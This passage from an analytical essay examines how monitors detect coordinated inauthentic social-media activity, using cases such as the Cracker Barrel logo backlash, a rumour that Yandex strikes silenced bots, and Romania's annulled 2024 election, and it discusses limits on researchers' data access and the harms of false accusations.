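PeakMetrics also treats identical wording as a clear sign of templated posts and reports that 70% of boycott posts used identical phrasing. But it flagged only 49% of boycott posts as likely automated. If both figures describe the same posts, at least 21% of boycott posts used identical phrasing without being flagged. People repeat slogans when they join a boycott, so identical wording alone is weak evidence of automation.

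Cyabra's *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel's $100M Logo Crisis* reports that the company's share price fell by 10.5% between 20 and 22 August, when activity by fake profiles peaked, and presents the fall as evidence of financial damage from manipulation. But genuine anger and press coverage were rising at the same time, so a correlation over three days can't separate their effects from those of the fake profiles. Cyabra counted 3,268 direct engagements from real profiles with the fake ones, which is few for a conversation that eventually exceeded two million posts.

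A company under criticism also has reason to welcome a large estimate of bot activity. Fortune (2025) reported that Cracker Barrel's customer traffic was already 16% below its 2019 level in the previous year, and that customers had complained about food quality and value. If executives attribute a backlash to bots, they may ignore unhappy customers. Bots may have amplified the reaction, but the published evidence can't establish by how much.

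### Checking a rumour about silent bots

Monitoring data can also be used to test a claim about bots. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X soon claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian-run accounts among supporters of the German party AfD, Donald Trump's movement and Reform UK. Six of the most widely shared posts had 6.3 million views in total.

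Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traced much of the evidence to a chart showing automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. Most of this traffic comes from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, so it would fall whenever Yandex went offline. The chart did not count social media accounts, but one popular version paired it with Reform UK's logo and a claim that the party's traffic had collapsed.

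Graphika, which maps online communities, then counted posts in the AfD-related communities it already followed:

| Sunday | Active accounts | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October | 1,037 | 42,040 |
| 11 October | 1,022 | 40,365 |

Posts fell by 4%. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%, so the drop was well within normal variation. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had shared a chart showing falls of 30% and 56% without giving a platform or source. The newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated his claim. Graphika found no loss of active accounts or heavy posters in any of the communities named in the rumour, and saw the clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities.

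This is strong evidence against a mass silence. The AfD communities could still have contained Russian accounts, because such accounts could run on servers unrelated to Yandex, and a few could disappear without visibly changing the total. Graphika also sells monitoring, but it gives counts, a past range and dates, so its reasoning is easier to assess than a bare percentage of fake accounts.

According to the same figures, the average active account in these communities published about 39 posts that Sunday, so a limit of 50 a day, as in Sivertsen's example, could flag many of their most enthusiastic members.

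Silence can be better evidence when the suspected accounts themselves stop posting. The Forward reported that Cyabra had identified about 26% of 5,083 accounts discussing Scottish independence as fake, and had linked them to Iran because they stopped posting for 16 days during Iran's war with Israel. To assess this, an analyst would need to know how many other accounts stopped posting over the same period, and whether Cyabra had flagged the suspected accounts before they went quiet. If Cyabra used the silence to select them, the silence couldn't also confirm the selection.

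### Romania's election on TikTok

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with almost 23% of the vote. Twelve days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the result, after intelligence services had alleged covert, coordinated promotion on social media. The evidence became public too late for voters to consider:

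| Date | Event | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | TikTok identified 22 accounts spreading misinformation and criticism of the government | TikTok |
| About 10 November | Some 25,000 accounts became active for Georgescu | TikTok; outsiders could see individual posts |
| 13–26 November | His campaign ranked ninth in the world on TikTok | Viewers saw the videos; the ranking covers days after the vote |
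| 24 November | First round of voting | Everyone |
| Late November | TikTok removed 78 accounts promoting him | TikTok, and the public in early December |
| 4 December | Romania's president released five secret reports | Everyone |
| 6 December | The court annulled the result | Everyone |
| December | TikTok removed a further 27,217 accounts | TikTok, which reported it afterwards |

The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* cites one of the secret reports as its source for the 25,000 accounts, and says that another 797 accounts dated from 2016 and had recently been reactivated. TVP World reports the TikTok ranking. Rogal and Gurban (2024) describe the release of the reports, in which Romanian agencies concluded that Georgescu's rise was "not a natural outcome".

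*Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024), by DFRLab, a research lab that investigates online influence operations, found spikes in activity on both platforms before the vote. Telegram served as an unofficial command hub for the campaign. But DFRLab published the analysis on 12 December, when researchers knew which candidate to look for. Before the vote, a candidate going viral could have looked genuinely popular.

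The 78 accounts in TikTok's two earlier actions had only 1,781 followers between them, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. VSquare reports that the network of 27,217 accounts TikTok removed in December had 70,800 followers, or fewer than three per account. Accounts with so few followers could have had little influence by posting to their own followers. They would have been more useful for boosting other people's videos, which fits TikTok's finding that they worked through a provider of fake engagement.

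A system that embeds popular posts would probably miss such accounts, because likes contain no text and comments from unknown accounts rarely attract attention. If a monitoring team collected the comments, they might form a clear cluster because their wording is similar. The cluster's label would then be something like "Georgescu is the right president for Romania", which real supporters would also write. Detecting the campaign would require data about the accounts and their engagement, much of which only TikTok had.

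TikTok replied that it was protecting the integrity of its platform. According to TikTok figures listed by the University of Portsmouth, the company has removed nearly 45 million fake likes and over 27 million fake follow requests in Romania since September 2024, and blocked more than 400,000 spam accounts. These totals show that TikTok's defences were active, but not what share of fake activity they missed. Removals months later also can't undo what voters have already seen.

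The evidence for coordination is stronger than the evidence about who arranged it. RFE/RL reported that Romania's intelligence service believed Russia had backed the promotion. But TikTok attributed the large network to a commercial provider aimed at a Romanian audience, and EDMO says the smaller network was based mainly in Romania. Ernst reports in *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections* that companies with ties to Ukraine paid some of the influencers. None of this rules out Russian direction, but the accounts' behaviour alone can't establish it.

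Monitors had more specific targets before the repeat election in May 2025. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* describes five weeks of monitoring that found 323 accounts impersonating candidates or parties. A monitor can check impersonation by asking the candidate, which is much easier than proving that supporters are acting together. Another network, of at least 215 accounts, took longer to expose. It had been active since December 2024, but DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova's Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) did not reveal it until August 2025.

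### Data that monitors cannot get

A monitoring system misses campaigns that leave no usable traces in the data it can access. Its overall recall is the share of campaigns visible in that data multiplied by its recall among those campaigns. If 60% of campaigns leave usable traces and the system finds 80% of them, overall recall is 48%. Better software could raise this to at most 60%. Private groups, deleted posts, and images or videos that the system cannot read all lower the limit.

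Public posts have also become harder to access. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) reports that X withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year. Meta offered a replacement, the Content Library, but only to selected researchers. Axios reported in *Meta shuts down data tool widely used by journalists* (2024) that news publishers, journalists and anyone with commercial interests could not use the Content Library.

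Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, defended the change by telling an audience that CrowdTangle was a "degrading tool" that could not measure how many people saw a post, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. That is a real limitation, since a post can draw many comments without reaching many people. But Meta had given the tool to election boards in every US state in 2020 to help them spot misinformation, and even a better replacement would not help newsrooms that can't use it.

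Arbiter fills only part of the gap. Baatar finds the Content Library better for locating specific posts and Arbiter better for broad patterns. SimPPL went through months of review for access to official interfaces and still faces limits on how much data it can request. It also buys data from vendors and accepts it from academics, and lawyers are reviewing the legal risks. These sources can change without notice, so a narrative may seem to fade on a platform when the tool has only lost access to some of the posts there.

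The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to provide public data to qualifying researchers. The Act's separate procedure for internal data, such as records of how a platform classifies content, opened in October 2025. The Commission added Reddit to the list of covered platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests for internal data by 20 May 2026 and had obtained none. An EU official told Brandstätter that the process was improving. In September, regulators had still approved no requests, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS that Bruns (2026) describes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Platforms also disagree about what counts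 as public data and handle requests for it differently.

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025 and received a refusal from the Irish regulator 114 days later, on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven criteria, including proof of researcher status and independence from commercial interests. Even an approval would come too late for early warning if it took this long. At the same pace, a team that applied when the 25,000 Romanian accounts became active would have received an answer in March, more than three months after the vote.

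The strict checks on access to internal data protect private individuals, because the data can reveal what they read, watch and say to one another. Researchers need a faster route to public data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and researcher access obligations, and Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reported that X had six months to carry it out. Even if X does so, many newsrooms and monitoring companies may not qualify for access, because the rules require researchers to be independent of commercial interests.

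### Who pays for an error

Critics object that monitoring can turn lawful speech into evidence of foreign influence. Shestokas and Vonholm had not hidden who they were, yet each had to defend himself after a computer labelled him. The harm also extends beyond the people on a list, because if a newspaper reports that bots are behind a political opinion, anyone who holds it can expect to be dismissed as fake.

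The danger is greater when a government wants to discredit protesters. Cyabra reported that fake profiles made up 34% of the conversation on X about Nepal's protests in September 2025, during which police opened fire and dozens of people died. According to Faktisk.no, experts told the *Kathmandu Post* that Cyabra had not clearly defined a fake profile. An unverified figure like this could help officials portray a real movement as artificial, although some profiles may well have been fake and may have encouraged violence. Cyabra also offers a service called "Tracking Civil Unrest". The TeleTwin tests suggest that false alarms can fall mainly on a few political communities.

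Defenders reply that studying public posts does not restrict anyone's speech. J.M. Berger, whose techniques Hamilton 68 used, stressed at its launch that some people sincerely hold views that Russia also promotes, and said that the project had not silenced anyone. SimPPL's co-founder, Swapneel Mehta, argues that collecting public conversations in the public interest should not be illegal. This is a reasonable defence of collection, but it doesn't address what happens after a monitor publishes an accusation or gives police a list of names.

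Publicizing a small campaign can spread its messages. The 78 accounts that TikTok removed in late November had fewer than 2,000 followers, so a national news story about their messages could have reached far more people than the accounts did. A monitor who finds a campaign that small could report it to the platform and publish only if it spreads, but outsiders would then have to trust the platform to act.

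The strongest argument for early warning is the harm done by acting late. By the time Romania's evidence was public, the authorities could only accept a result they considered manipulated or cancel an election in which millions of people had voted. *France's cyber agency warns TikTok manipulation could again hit Romania's vote* reports that the annulment led to protests and political instability. A warning of an unexplained surge two weeks earlier would have been less dramatic and would not have required proof of Russian involvement.

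The level of evidence should therefore depend on what the monitor plans to do. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected campaign is real, *F* the harm of acting if it isn't, and *L* the harm of failing to act if it is. Acting causes less expected harm when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+L}$$

In the flooded town, asking a colleague to examine 12 accounts wastes an hour if the suspicion is wrong, while ignoring a real campaign could lose the charity much of its support. If *L* is 19 times *F*, a 5% chance that the campaign is real is enough to justify the check. Publishing the account holders' names as paid agents could ruin innocent people, and waiting another day to verify them may do little harm. If *F* is 19 times *L*, the same formula requires a 95% chance. A cluster of similar posts can easily justify the check, but publishing the names would need evidence such as payment records or messages giving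 the accounts instructions.
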